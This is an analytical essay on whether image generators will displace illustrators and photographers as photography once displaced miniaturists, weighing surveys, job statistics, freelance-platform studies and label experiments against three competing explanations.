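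Much of photography's early market came from people who wanted a record of a face. A mother whose son was emigrating in 1855 would have had no use for a convincing picture of someone else. That demand therefore does not carry over to image generators, whose market has to come from other uses, such as illustration, decoration and designs for things that nobody has built yet.

Image generators put at risk some artists whom photography did not. A generator can make a picture of heaven as easily as one of a street, so Imas's reassurance to artists, a remark by Munch that nobody could use a camera in heaven or hell, doesn't apply to generators. Painting in a less realistic style doesn't protect artists either. According to *Unlimited Editions* (2025), Impressionism is one of the styles that people reproduce most, both by hand and with generators.

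The difference between records and inventions is not absolute, however. Users can give a generator a photograph of a real person and ask for a portrait based on it, as colourists once painted over photographs. Many photographs are also not bought as records. An advertiser who needs a picture of a smiling family usually does not care whether the family exists. *AI will spell the end of photography*, an opinion piece in the London business newspaper City AM, warns that "we may not need photographers at all". That seems plausible for advertising, but not for weddings or news, where customers want to see what happened.

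**Generators learn from artists' work.** Developers train them on huge collections of pictures and captions, mostly copied from the web. The Milwaukee Independent, an American news site, argues that this makes the comparison with photography misleading, because photography "did not develop by feeding off the creative work of others". In *A Catalog of “AI” Art Analogies*, Hertzmann (2023) acknowledges that his own analogy leaves out training data and understates the harm to people's careers.

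People often reply that human artists also learn by studying other people's pictures. Hertzmann agrees that all art builds on earlier art, but thinks it is wrong to say that a model learns just as a person does. He also points out limits on what humans may copy.

Photographers also used other people's work, as Niépce and Bingham did when they copied engravings, but copying pictures was only one use of the camera. A portrait photographer needed a sitter and some light, and could have worked in a town where nobody had ever painted. But image generators, as developers now build them, could not work without a large supply of existing pictures.

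The source of the training data may not matter to a client choosing between an illustrator and a generator. It matters more to artists trying to adapt. An illustrator who develops a popular new style may soon find people asking a generator for pictures in that style, sometimes naming the illustrator. The use of their pictures for training also gives artists a claim to payment that miniaturists never had. If courts or governments required developers to pay for training pictures, generators might become more expensive, or artists might receive some of the income.

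**Image generators can imitate many kinds of picture at once.** Photography affected one trade at a time, reaching miniaturists some forty years before most magazine engravers. People who lost work in one trade could often move to another. One generator can produce a cartoon, a watercolour landscape and an advertisement within minutes. Manovich's *A Medium That Thinks* describes AI as a medium that "understands all other media". An illustrator who moves from book covers to greeting cards may therefore face competition from the same generator in both trades.

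A reader who replied to Imas's essay argued that photography automated the representation of things, but AI automates the whole "middle layer" of creative work, including drafts, style and technical skill. If everyone can produce polished work, skill no longer helps an artist stand out. The reader expected more people to make art but fewer to gain lasting recognition for it.

Álvarez-Teleña and Díez-Fernández (2026), in *Advances in Art*, go further and say that generative AI differs from earlier artistic tools "in kind", because it simulates the work of the mind and not just the hand. Yet they also argue that photography liberated painting and that AI may do the same. These claims are hard to combine, because the more generators differ from earlier tools, the less we can learn about them from what happened after 1839.

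Hertzmann replies that photography also automated something that people thought only artists could do. He expects imitation to be a temporary stage, since early photographers copied paintings and early films looked like stage plays. After that, he thinks, people with artistic skill would be best placed to use the new tools. He may be right, but pictorialist photographers were still imitating paintings seventy years after Daguerre's announcement, so the imitation stage could last for most of an illustrator's career.

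Artists who master the tools could also reduce the number of artists a client needs. Suppose a studio buys 300 pictures a year from three illustrators, who make 100 each. If a generator lets each of them make 300, one illustrator can do all the work, and the other two keep their jobs only if the studio wants 900 pictures. This is possible, since demand for photographs grew enormously as they became cheaper. But clients who need one picture for each article may not want three just because pictures cost less.

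Image generators have spread faster than photography did. According to Oppenlaender, the online community of Midjourney, a popular image generator, grew to more than 10 million users in less than a year. Daguerre's process became public in 1839, but London's portrait studios began to multiply only in about 1853. Miniaturists therefore had about fourteen years to learn another trade, whereas by 2026 illustrators had had only four years since text-to-image systems became popular.

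The comparison exaggerates the difference, because joining an online community is more like buying Daguerre's manual than opening a studio. The manual was immediately popular in 1839, so curiosity spread quickly then too. Rapid displacement is not new either, since cinema musicians were also displaced quickly, but their case offers little reassurance to people who need to earn a living.

### What each explanation predicts

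A simple model helps to show how the three explanations apply to image generators. Suppose a client can pay an illustrator 400 for a picture or spend 10 on making one with a generator. The model uses three other quantities:

- *U* is how much the illustrator's picture is worth to the client for its intended use.
- *M* is how much extra the picture is worth to the client because of who made it.
- *q* is how well the generated picture does the job compared with the illustrator's. If *q* is 0.5, it is half as useful.

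The client gains *U* + *M* − 400 by hiring the illustrator and *qU* − 10 by using the generator. A client who would otherwise have hired the illustrator will therefore switch when:

(1 − *q*)*U* + *M* < 390

The left side is what the client gives up by switching, and 390 is the money saved. The table gives four invented clients.

| Client | *U* | *M* | Choice when *q* = 0.5 | Choice when *q* = 0.9 |
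|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsletter editor | 500 | 0 | Generator | Generator |
| Game studio | 2,000 | 0 | Illustrator | Generator |
| Art collector | 300 | 5,000 | Illustrator | Illustrator |
| Organiser of a village fair | 50 | 0 | Generator | Generator |

The newsletter editor switches to a generator first because a mediocre picture is good enough. The game studio switches only when the generator improves, because a poor design would cost it more than it saved, and the collector never switches. The organiser of the fair also uses a generator, but illustrators lose nothing from this because the organiser would not have paid 400 for a picture.

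**The demand explanation** predicts that illustrators will lose the most work where clients need a picture for a practical purpose and care little who made it (low *M*). Likely examples are stock illustrations, simple advertisements and pictures for company newsletters. It also predicts that many people will use generators to make pictures they would never have paid for. If so, counting generated pictures would greatly exaggerate illustrators' losses, as counting photographs does for miniaturists.

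The effect of image generators depends on exactly what the client is paying for. In 2022 Hertzmann joined a discussion with architects, who seemed unconcerned about AI even when it imitated their own firms' styles. Their clients were paying for buildings, so faster pictures could only help. A freelance artist who draws buildings for architects might have been more worried.

To avoid circular reasoning, we need to measure how much clients care about the artist before we see whether they switch to generators. We could check whether they ask for a particular person or print the artist's name beside the picture. Suppose generators did two kinds of work equally well and cheaply, but clients chose the artist by name for only one of them. If artists lost both kinds of work at the same rate, that would count against the demand explanation.

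**The superiority explanation** predicts that losses will spread as generators improve and *q* rises. Work for which any attractive picture will do should be lost first, and work that has to match exact instructions later. Early text-to-image systems gave users limited control. Oppenlaender notes that some accepted only about 75 tokens (words or parts of words) and had to fill in whatever the description left out. Users often had to settle for a picture that was good enough, which may suit a newsletter but not a comic that needs the same character in forty drawings.

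Concept art could follow this order too. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Traditional Art Forms* (2025), generators can produce first-pass designs for characters and props in seconds. If the superiority explanation is right, studios will probably use generators for rough designs first, and for finished ones once the tools allow precise changes.

Timing is the best test of the superiority explanation, as it was for the engravers. If illustrators kept a type of work for years after generators could do it equally well at a much lower total cost, that would count against the explanation. So would large losses of work before generators could do it, although some employers might stop hiring because they expected the technology to improve.

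In the model, improving the generators eventually stops drawing more clients away from illustrators. When *q* reaches 1, the generated picture is as useful as the illustrator's, and only clients with an *M* of at least 390 still hire the illustrator. If generated pictures became more useful than hand-made ones, *q* would rise above 1, and some of those clients would switch too.

The standing explanation predicts that the art world's respect will protect gallery artists but not anonymous commercial artists. Miniatures offer some support for the prediction about gallery artists. Menick reports that the Royal Academy began exhibiting hundreds of them again in the 1890s and continued for about two decades. Illustrators might see a similar revival, but the revival of miniatures came half a century after photography and did not restore the miniaturists' old trade in everyday likenesses.

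The protection may also cover only a few people. Shaw, in an article for the art fair Art Basel, warns that money could become concentrated among technology companies and a handful of famous artists. A painter who shows in a small local gallery has some standing, but perhaps not enough to make a living.

Prestige also depends on buyers knowing who made the picture. In the 2026 interview with Bauman, Hertzmann said people could always tell a photograph from a painting, but often cannot tell whether someone used AI to make a picture. He called this a real difference between photography and AI. Even in 2017, according to Frank, people in one test mistook computer-generated works for human ones at least 75 per cent of the time.

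However, the art market has long dealt with pictures whose makers are hard to identify by eye. Frank points out that a painting loses nearly all its value when experts decide that Rembrandt did not paint it, even though the picture has not changed. Galleries could keep records of how an artist made each work. This would be harder for an illustrator who sells digital files to strangers.

High prices for generated art would not necessarily refute the standing explanation. In 2018 Christie's sold a computer-generated portrait by the French art collective Obvious for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate. It was the auction house's first sale of AI art, so the buyer may have been paying for the collective's name and the occasion. It would be better evidence against the explanation if respected gallery artists' sales fell as generators spread while sales of other luxury goods held steady,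 or if anonymous commercial artists kept their work as well as gallery artists did.

The demand and standing explanations can be hard to tell apart because both predict that clients with a high *M* will stay. They differ on why *M* is high. Someone might commission a dog portrait from a painter whose videos they enjoy, although no critic has heard of the painter. The demand explanation predicts that such painters will keep their customers, while the standing explanation gives no reason to expect this. Conversely, a law firm might hang a respected artist's prints in a corridor only because it wants something pleasant on the wall. The demand explanation then predicts that the firm will switch to generated pictures, while the standing explanation predicts that it will keep buying the artist's work.

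Publishers' rules can also protect artists. The journal *Nature* does not accept fully AI-generated images, according to Imas. When a university department commissioned a picture for a study published there, the Spanish collage artist Chema Mendez made it from out-of-copyright paintings and scientific drawings. He kept the commission even though a generator might have made an attractive picture more cheaply. None of the three explanations would have predicted this from the picture's quality or the artist's prestige alone.

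## What has happened to illustrators and other picture makers since 2022

In a 2026 survey by Britain's Association of Illustrators, 46 per cent of respondents said they had lost work because a client used generative AI instead, up from 32 per cent a year earlier. The demand and superiority explanations both predict losses like these. But illustrators also lose commissions for other reasons, and those who have lost work to AI are the most likely to answer a survey about it.

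### Illustrators

The association received 549 responses, and the Beijing newspaper 新京报 summarised many of the results in *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026). More than half of the respondents said their income from illustration had fallen over the previous 12 months, with 22 per cent reporting a fall of more than half. Clients had pressed 31 per cent to accept lower fees and 27 per cent to work to shorter deadlines.

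Some respondents knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate the loss. More than half of them estimated that they had lost £2,500 or more over 12 months, four in ten £5,000 or more, and nearly a quarter £10,000 or more.

The association recruited respondents through an online invitation, *AI and the Future of Illustration*, and asked readers to share the survey with illustrators, agents and graduates, so the sample was not random. The invitation began with a list of harms: reduced fees, imitation of artists' styles and unauthorised use of their work. The association said it would use the answers in campaigning. It also welcomed responses from illustrators whom AI had not affected, but they had less reason to spend ten minutes on the questions.

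If illustrators who had lost work were three times as likely to respond as the others, a true rate of 22 per cent would produce the reported 46 per cent. The same bias in 2025 would put that year's true rate at about 14 per cent. The true rate is therefore very uncertain, but the rise is harder to dismiss, unless the kind of people who responded also changed.

The respondents may well have changed. Sixty per cent of those who considered themselves part of a marginalised group had lost work to AI, compared with 36 per cent of the rest. For the total to be 46 per cent, about 42 per cent of respondents must have been in the first group. If only a fifth had been, the same rates would have given a total of 41 per cent. The association's report also drew on a 2025 survey of 5,000 people. If the 32 per cent comes from that survey, the respondents behind the 32 and 46 per cent figures could differ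 in many ways.

The question also seems to have been whether illustrators had ever lost work to AI. If so, someone who lost a commission in 2024 would answer yes in both 2025 and 2026, and the percentage could rise even if new losses were slowing. But a client who makes a picture with a generator may never contact an illustrator, and the survey would miss that loss.

A 2024 Society of Authors survey fits the upward trend. In it, 26 per cent of illustrators said they had lost work to AI, according to the European Writers' Council's *SoA Survey UK* (2024). The Bookseller reported that the 787 respondents also included novelists, journalists and translators, so the number of illustrators was much smaller. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes a campaign report against unregulated AI, published by a coalition that includes both the Society and the Association of Illustrators. Both organisations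 wanted politicians to act on their figures, though that doesn't make the figures wrong.

The association warned in its report against blaming AI for all of illustrators' difficulties, because the economy was weak and clients had been cutting creative budgets for years. That warning is a reason to trust the association, but these other causes make it hard to tell how much of the falls in income is due to AI. For example, a magazine that cuts its art budget and then uses a generator might not have hired an illustrator even if generators did not exist.

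The surveys support the prediction that some clients would switch. They do little to distinguish the demand explanation from the superiority explanation, because the published summaries do not compare losses for different uses of a picture. A higher rate of loss for newsletters than for signed book covers, for example, would have been more informative.

### Working from generated pictures

The survey's results on how commissions have changed are more useful for separating the explanations. Clients had sent 62 per cent of respondents AI images as part of a brief or mood board (a collection of pictures showing the look a client wants), and had asked 36 per cent to copy, alter or redraw an AI image.

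Comics artists have lost jobs to AI, and clients have also hired them to redraw or refine generated art, according to Corrêa de Brito's article on a Brazilian comics site, *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (2026). Hyperallergic's *In a New Documentary, Artists Get Candid About AI* (2026) describes an American documentary in which an artist recalls a client who wanted an AI image remade in her style.

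This supports the superiority explanation's prediction that clients would use generators for rough designs before finished ones. Like the miniaturists who coloured photographs in other people's studios, an illustrator who redraws a client's generated picture keeps an income but has less say in the composition.

However, clients may have a legal reason to pay for redrawing. American law does not give copyright to a picture made entirely by a machine, so a publisher that wants to own the copyright to a character may need a human artist even when the generated version looks finished. If this is the main reason clients pay for redrawing, the amount of that work depends on copyright law as much as on the quality of generators.

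Other surveys of illustrators' incomes are less gloomy. The Daily Cartoonist (2025) reported on a survey of about 1,500 illustrators in which median earnings were rising for those working full-time in the United States and Britain, though not for everyone. More illustrators were also taking jobs outside the field.

These two results may be connected. Suppose five full-time illustrators earn £10,000, £20,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £50,000, so the median is £30,000. If the two who earn least take other jobs and illustrate only at weekends, the median for the remaining full-timers rises to £40,000, although nobody has had a pay rise. Median full-time earnings can therefore rise despite heavy losses at the cheap end of the trade, which is where we would look for losses given the history of miniatures.

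Some illustrators have done well. *The Market for Imperfection*, an article based on conversations with agents and artists at the end of 2025, describes agencies that thrived because clients wanted visible brushstrokes. That fits the demand explanation, or the standing explanation if these clients want the prestige of hiring an artist. The article relies on anecdotes from people who sell illustration, so it is evidence that this market exists but not that it is large.

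### Photographers

Photography once displaced some hand-made pictures, and now photographers are reporting losses of their own. In January 2026 the Association of Photographers, a British professional body, published a survey in which 58 per cent of respondents said they had lost work to generative AI. About 600 of its 3,000 members replied, according to PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026).

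About 348 respondents had lost work. The true rate across the whole membership would be 12 per cent if none of the 2,400 members who did not respond had lost any, and 92 per cent if all of them had. We cannot narrow this range from the survey alone.

The rate was the same as in the association's 2025 survey, while the average reported loss rose from about £14,400 to £34,900, according to Videomaker's *Survey shows that 58% of photographers have lost commissioned work*. This might mean that generators had begun to replace more expensive work, as the superiority explanation predicts. But a few large losses can raise an average a lot. If 100 photographers gave estimates, one who lost a £500,000 advertising account would raise the average by £5,000.

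Respondents also reported that their income rose 10 per cent over the year, although commissions fell. Perhaps those who kept their clients charged more or took on larger jobs. Some may also have counted work they hoped to get as lost income. Members also removed pictures from their websites, reducing the number visible by 46 per cent. The association attributed this to fear that AI companies would copy them.

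The losses may have been mostly in advertising, since customers for wedding and news pictures still need a record of what happened. To test this, the association would need to publish separate figures for each kind of work.

### The 200,000 lost jobs

Headlines in September 2026 blamed AI for the loss of more than 200,000 creative jobs in the United States. The figure comes from *AI and the Fall? of the Creative Class* (Politano, 2026), a data journalist's analysis of official employment statistics that is more cautious about the cause.

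Politano counted jobs in film, sound recording, publishing, broadcasting, streaming, graphic design and the arts over four years and found losses, about 50,000 of them in the last year. The only comparable declines in modern American media employment were during the recessions of 2001 and 2008.

Illustrators and other picture makers account for only a small part of this total. Film and sound recording accounted for nearly half of the losses, and written publishing for more than 70,000. That leaves a few tens of thousands for everything else, including graphic design. The official monthly counts by industry also exclude self-employed people, including most illustrators, so they don't measure how much work freelancers have lost.

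The analysis does not isolate AI's exact effect, which Politano calls extremely difficult to prove because media companies are secretive about their use of AI and Hollywood has also been merging studios, moving production abroad and losing viewers to social media. Newspapers and magazines had been shedding jobs for decades. Politano thinks the clearest sign of AI's influence is that every part of the digital arts was losing jobs while in-person entertainment kept growing.

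That pattern is some evidence of an effect from AI, but it could have other causes. If people watched fewer television dramas and more amateur videos, studios would also cut jobs and concert halls would not. Online video began to grow long before image generators existed. *Creative Industries Have Been Eviscerated by AI, Data Shows* (Wilkins, 2026) reported the same figures, but its headline treated AI as the established cause.

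Politano's total is also easy to confuse with an older forecast. The Animation Guild's *Future Unscripted* (2024), a study published that January by the consulting firm CVL Economics, estimated that AI would disrupt more than 200,000 American entertainment jobs by 2026, as Slashdot's *The Problem With Letting AI Do the Grunt Work* notes. Disrupted jobs do not necessarily disappear. Politano's similar total covers different industries and includes losses from every cause, so it does not confirm the forecast.

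Other totals cover wider or narrower groups. Axios (2026) reported 370,000 jobs lost from the American information sector, which includes telephone companies and web hosting. In April, *Creative Disruption* (2026), a report by Otis College, an art college in Los Angeles, found that California had lost 114,000 creative jobs.

| Source | Jobs | What the figure covers | Does it isolate AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
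| Politano | More than 200,000 lost over four years to 2026 | American film, publishing, broadcasting, design and arts employment | No |
| Axios | 370,000 lost since 2022 | The American information sector, including telecoms | No |
| Otis College | 114,000 lost from late 2022 to 2025 | California's creative industries, including fashion | It tries to, indirectly |
| The Animation Guild | More than 200,000 disrupted by 2026 | American entertainment jobs | It is a forecast, not a count |

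### Whether AI caused the job losses

The Otis report concludes that AI was not responsible for California's losses. Its best evidence uses researchers' scores of how many of each job's tasks AI could do. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the quarter of California's creative occupations with the highest scores grew faster than the rest of the state's economy. Artists, writers and software developers gained jobs, while actors and dancers lost them.

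This is evidence against a general collapse in creative employment caused by AI. It is weaker evidence about illustrators, because the group includes software developers, whose numbers could hide a fall in a smaller occupation. The scores also measure what AI could do in principle, and many were designed mainly with language models in mind.

The report also estimated how many jobs California would have lost if it had followed national and industry trends, and attributed the remaining 57,000 losses to conditions in the state, such as high costs. It found that California had not done worst, relative to the rest of the country, in the industries most exposed to AI.

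This method would miss an effect that was the same everywhere. If AI eliminated one in ten design jobs in every state, California would do no worse than the country as a whole. The comparison would then show no effect of AI, and the losses would appear in the half of the total attributed to the industry. The report has good evidence that AI did not cause California's additional losses, but this test does not establish its stronger claim that AI is not responsible for the decline.

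National studies reach similar conclusions and have some of the same weaknesses. In a 2026 paper for the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, the economist Makridis compared artistic occupations that are more exposed to AI with those that are less exposed. Makridis wrote in an article for the polling company Gallup that early data "do not show a collapse in artistic work". But the measure of exposure comes from research on language models, so it may understate the exposure of painters, whose tasks could be easy for an image generator even if a chatbot can't do them.

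Adobe's *How AI Is Redistributing Creative Work* (2026) found more advertisements for creative jobs in the second of two samples taken six months apart, and describes the change as redistribution rather than replacement. Six months is a short time, and hiring varies with the season. Adobe also sells image generators, so it benefits if artists believe this conclusion.

Employment figures do not show that creative workers in general have lost their jobs to AI, just as the 1861 census did not show that painters in general had lost theirs to photography. Both categories are so broad that losses in a small trade might not show up in the totals.

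### How studios use AI

The Otis report cites a national Census Bureau survey in which 46 per cent of American publishers and 43 per cent of film and sound companies had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 20 per cent of all businesses and 19 per cent of those in performing arts and sports. The question covered any business function, so a film company that used AI only to answer emails counted as a user.

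Researchers also interviewed more than 20 creative professionals in California. In post-production, the work done on a film after shooting, they found that AI was most reliable for tasks with an obvious right answer, such as rotoscoping (tracing a figure frame by frame to separate it from the background) and removing a stunt performer's wires from the picture. Nobody interviewed said AI had replaced a whole role, but people who had already left the industry were less likely to be interviewed.

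This partly answers the objection that nobody can say in advance which tasks are mechanical enough to disappear. We can usually tell beforehand whether a result will be easy to check, as it is when the task is to remove a wire from a picture. Illustration doesn't fit this rule well. There is no single right picture for a company newsletter, yet a client who isn't particular can accept a generated one immediately.

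An art director at a video game studio told the researchers that the studio did not use AI at all, because its fans were strongly against it and the technology was "just not quite efficient enough at drawing 2D art". The first reason fits the demand explanation and the second fits the superiority explanation, so the studio will be a better test of the two once generators meet its technical needs.

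Some workers use AI without telling anyone because they fear looking replaceable. Adobe's *How creatives are thinking about AI* (2026) sorts nearly 2,000 creative workers in the United States, Britain and Japan into four groups, ranging from enthusiasts to sceptical veterans. Most were neither keen users nor opponents. We can learn little about displacement from surveys of AI adoption, because an illustrator can use a generator every day and still be losing clients.

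### Freelance platforms before and after generators

Freelance platforms offer better evidence of cause, because researchers can compare work that generators can do with work they cannot. A weak economy is a likely reason if clients post fewer jobs of every kind, but generators are a better explanation if jobs for artists fall further than the others just after generators appear.

For *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu analysed nearly 1.4 million job advertisements posted on a large freelance platform between July 2021 and July 2023. Within a year of the release of DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling had fallen by about 17 per cent relative to kinds of work that AI affected less.

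In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024), Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou followed individual freelancers on another large platform. They found that those who sold images got less work and earned less after DALL-E 2 and Midjourney appeared. A good record on the platform did not protect them, and there were some signs that the best freelancers lost more than the rest.

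Both studies support the prediction that clients will replace human-made pictures with generated ones when they do not care much who made the picture. The losses also came early, when generators still handled hands, lettering and exact instructions poorly. This timing fits the demand explanation well, since some clients evidently had simple needs. It also fits the superiority explanation if "better" mainly means cheaper and faster.

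If generators had taken only careless work, highly rated freelancers should have been safer than others, but they were not. Perhaps they charged more, so clients could save more by switching. A five-star rating on a website is not the same as artistic prestige, so this result does not refute the standing explanation, but it suggests that skill alone does not protect an anonymous artist.

These studies have limits. The technology industry, which hires many designers, was cutting costs in late 2022 and 2023, and could have cut design work more than other freelance jobs. Some clients may also have moved to another platform. Both studies cover only the first months after the release of generators, so they do not show whether work later recovered or fell further.

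### Picture markets that admitted AI

Stock-image libraries license ready-made pictures to publishers, advertisers and others who need an illustration quickly. Adobe Stock has accepted AI-generated pictures since 2022, and by the spring of 2025 they made up nearly half of its collection. That share shows how cheap the pictures are to make, but it doesn't measure how many customers bought.

In *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025), Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a large online image marketplace before and after AI pictures went on sale there. The number of pictures for sale grew enormously, and buyers made more purchases overall. But AI pictures crowded out human-made ones, and many artists who did not use AI stopped offering new work.

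The market therefore grew while human artists lost sales, as probably also happened in the portrait trade after 1839. Both the demand and superiority explanations predict this. Artistic standing could not have protected stock artists much, because buyers search by subject and rarely know the artist's name.

Pixiv is a Japanese website where artists share illustrations, not necessarily for clients. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, by Kim, Jin and Lee, found that illustrations there received fewer bookmarks after an AI image generator launched. Illustrators reduced their uploads most if they drew characters from series, such as *Pokémon*, for which AI users had posted large numbers of pictures.

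The difference between series is evidence against a general loss of interest in drawing, which would not affect artists of one cartoon more than another. But looking at pictures on Pixiv is mostly free, so the cause is competition for attention rather than on price. Artists who lose attention can still lose money, because many use the site to find people who will commission or support them.

Illustrators who faced more competition from AI also avoided the tags that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of series. The reassuring argument predicts this kind of adaptation. It is too early to tell how well it works, because an AI user can switch to a new series faster than someone who draws by hand.

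### Whether people can tell, and whether they care

Many people say they prefer human art. Béchard and Kreiman surveyed 150 people in the United States for *People Want AI To Help Artists, Not Be The Artist* and found that most disliked the idea of AI-generated art and thought human art had more emotional depth. But the survey asked about people's opinions, which can differ from what they buy. Americans who signed cards in support of cinema musicians, for example, kept buying tickets for films with recorded sound.

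Experiments with labels give clearer evidence, because researchers can change the stated maker without changing the image. Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues (2023) showed people AI-generated paintings that were randomly labelled as made by a human or by AI. Participants rated the paintings higher for beauty, depth and worth when the label named a human maker. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar (2023) found a similar bias in six experiments with almost 3,000 people.

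These results support the standing explanation's claim that people value a picture partly for its maker, but they fit the demand explanation equally well. Neither experiment shows that people value the maker enough to pay an artist's wages. A client who can save £390 by using a generator will not give that up for a human label they value at £20.

The preference also depends on knowing who made the picture. In late 2024 about 11,000 readers of the blogger Scott Alexander tried to sort 50 pictures into human and AI art. The median score was 60 per cent; random guessing would have given 50. The two pictures they liked most were AI-generated. Alexander had chosen good AI pictures and left out some with obvious faults, so a random sample would probably have been easier to identify.

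Microsoft found much the same with more ordinary pictures. In an online quiz it reported in 2025, more than 12,500 people judged whether images were real or generated, and 62 per cent of their roughly 287,000 answers were right. Image generators have improved since both tests, so people are unlikely to do better by eye in late 2026.

This weakens the standing explanation's prediction for artists who sell digital files to strangers, but not for artists who can meet the buyer, show unfinished sketches or sell a physical painting.

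### Galleries and portraits

Galleries have mostly avoided AI art. In a survey by Artsy, an online art marketplace, only 9 per cent of gallery professionals considered it a legitimate new medium, and a quarter called it a destabilising force. Forty-one per cent said AI rarely came up in conversations with collectors, and 16 per cent said collectors actively avoided it.

This is what the standing explanation predicts, although galleries that sell human art have an interest in saying so. Auction results are mixed. Christie's held a sale of AI art in New York in early 2025, and more than 6,000 people signed a letter asking it to cancel. The sale brought in about $729,000, which is small for a major auction house but more than Christie's had expected. Many of the pictures came from artists already known for working with computers, so their reputations probably raised the prices.

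Spending on human art has fallen, but not in a way that points to AI. The annual report by Art Basel and the bank UBS estimated that the value of art sales worldwide fell by 12 per cent in 2024, while the number of sales rose by 3 per cent. The largest falls were in the most expensive works. If generated pictures were replacing paintings, sales of cheap decorative pictures should have fallen first.

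Painted portraits are harder to track because most are commissioned privately. The growth in generated likenesses is much better documented. In March 2025 OpenAI added a new image generator to ChatGPT, and users began turning family photographs into drawings in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. In about a week, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images of all kinds with the generator.

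Almost none of those users would otherwise have hired an artist, so this is strong evidence that the market expanded, as the demand explanation predicts. Portrait artists may still have lost work. If one image in 10,000 replaced a commission, they lost 70,000 commissions. The people most at risk were probably those who had been selling cartoon portraits online for a few pounds, much as cheap photographs threatened the silhouette cutters of the 1840s more than they threatened Queen Victoria's miniaturist.

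### News photography

News agencies still need somebody at the scene. The Associated Press told its journalists in 2023 not to use generative AI to add anything to a photograph or remove anything from it, and not to publish generated pictures as real. After photographers objected, World Press Photo, which runs a leading photojournalism competition, dropped a plan that year to admit generated images in one category.

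These rules support the demand explanation, because readers of news want to see what happened, but they don't protect photographers' jobs. The *Chicago Sun-Times* dismissed all 28 of its full-time photographers in 2013, nine years before image generators became popular, and asked reporters to take pictures with their phones. Editors can now get real pictures from passers-by, so news photographers may lose their jobs to cheaper cameras even if generators don't replace them.
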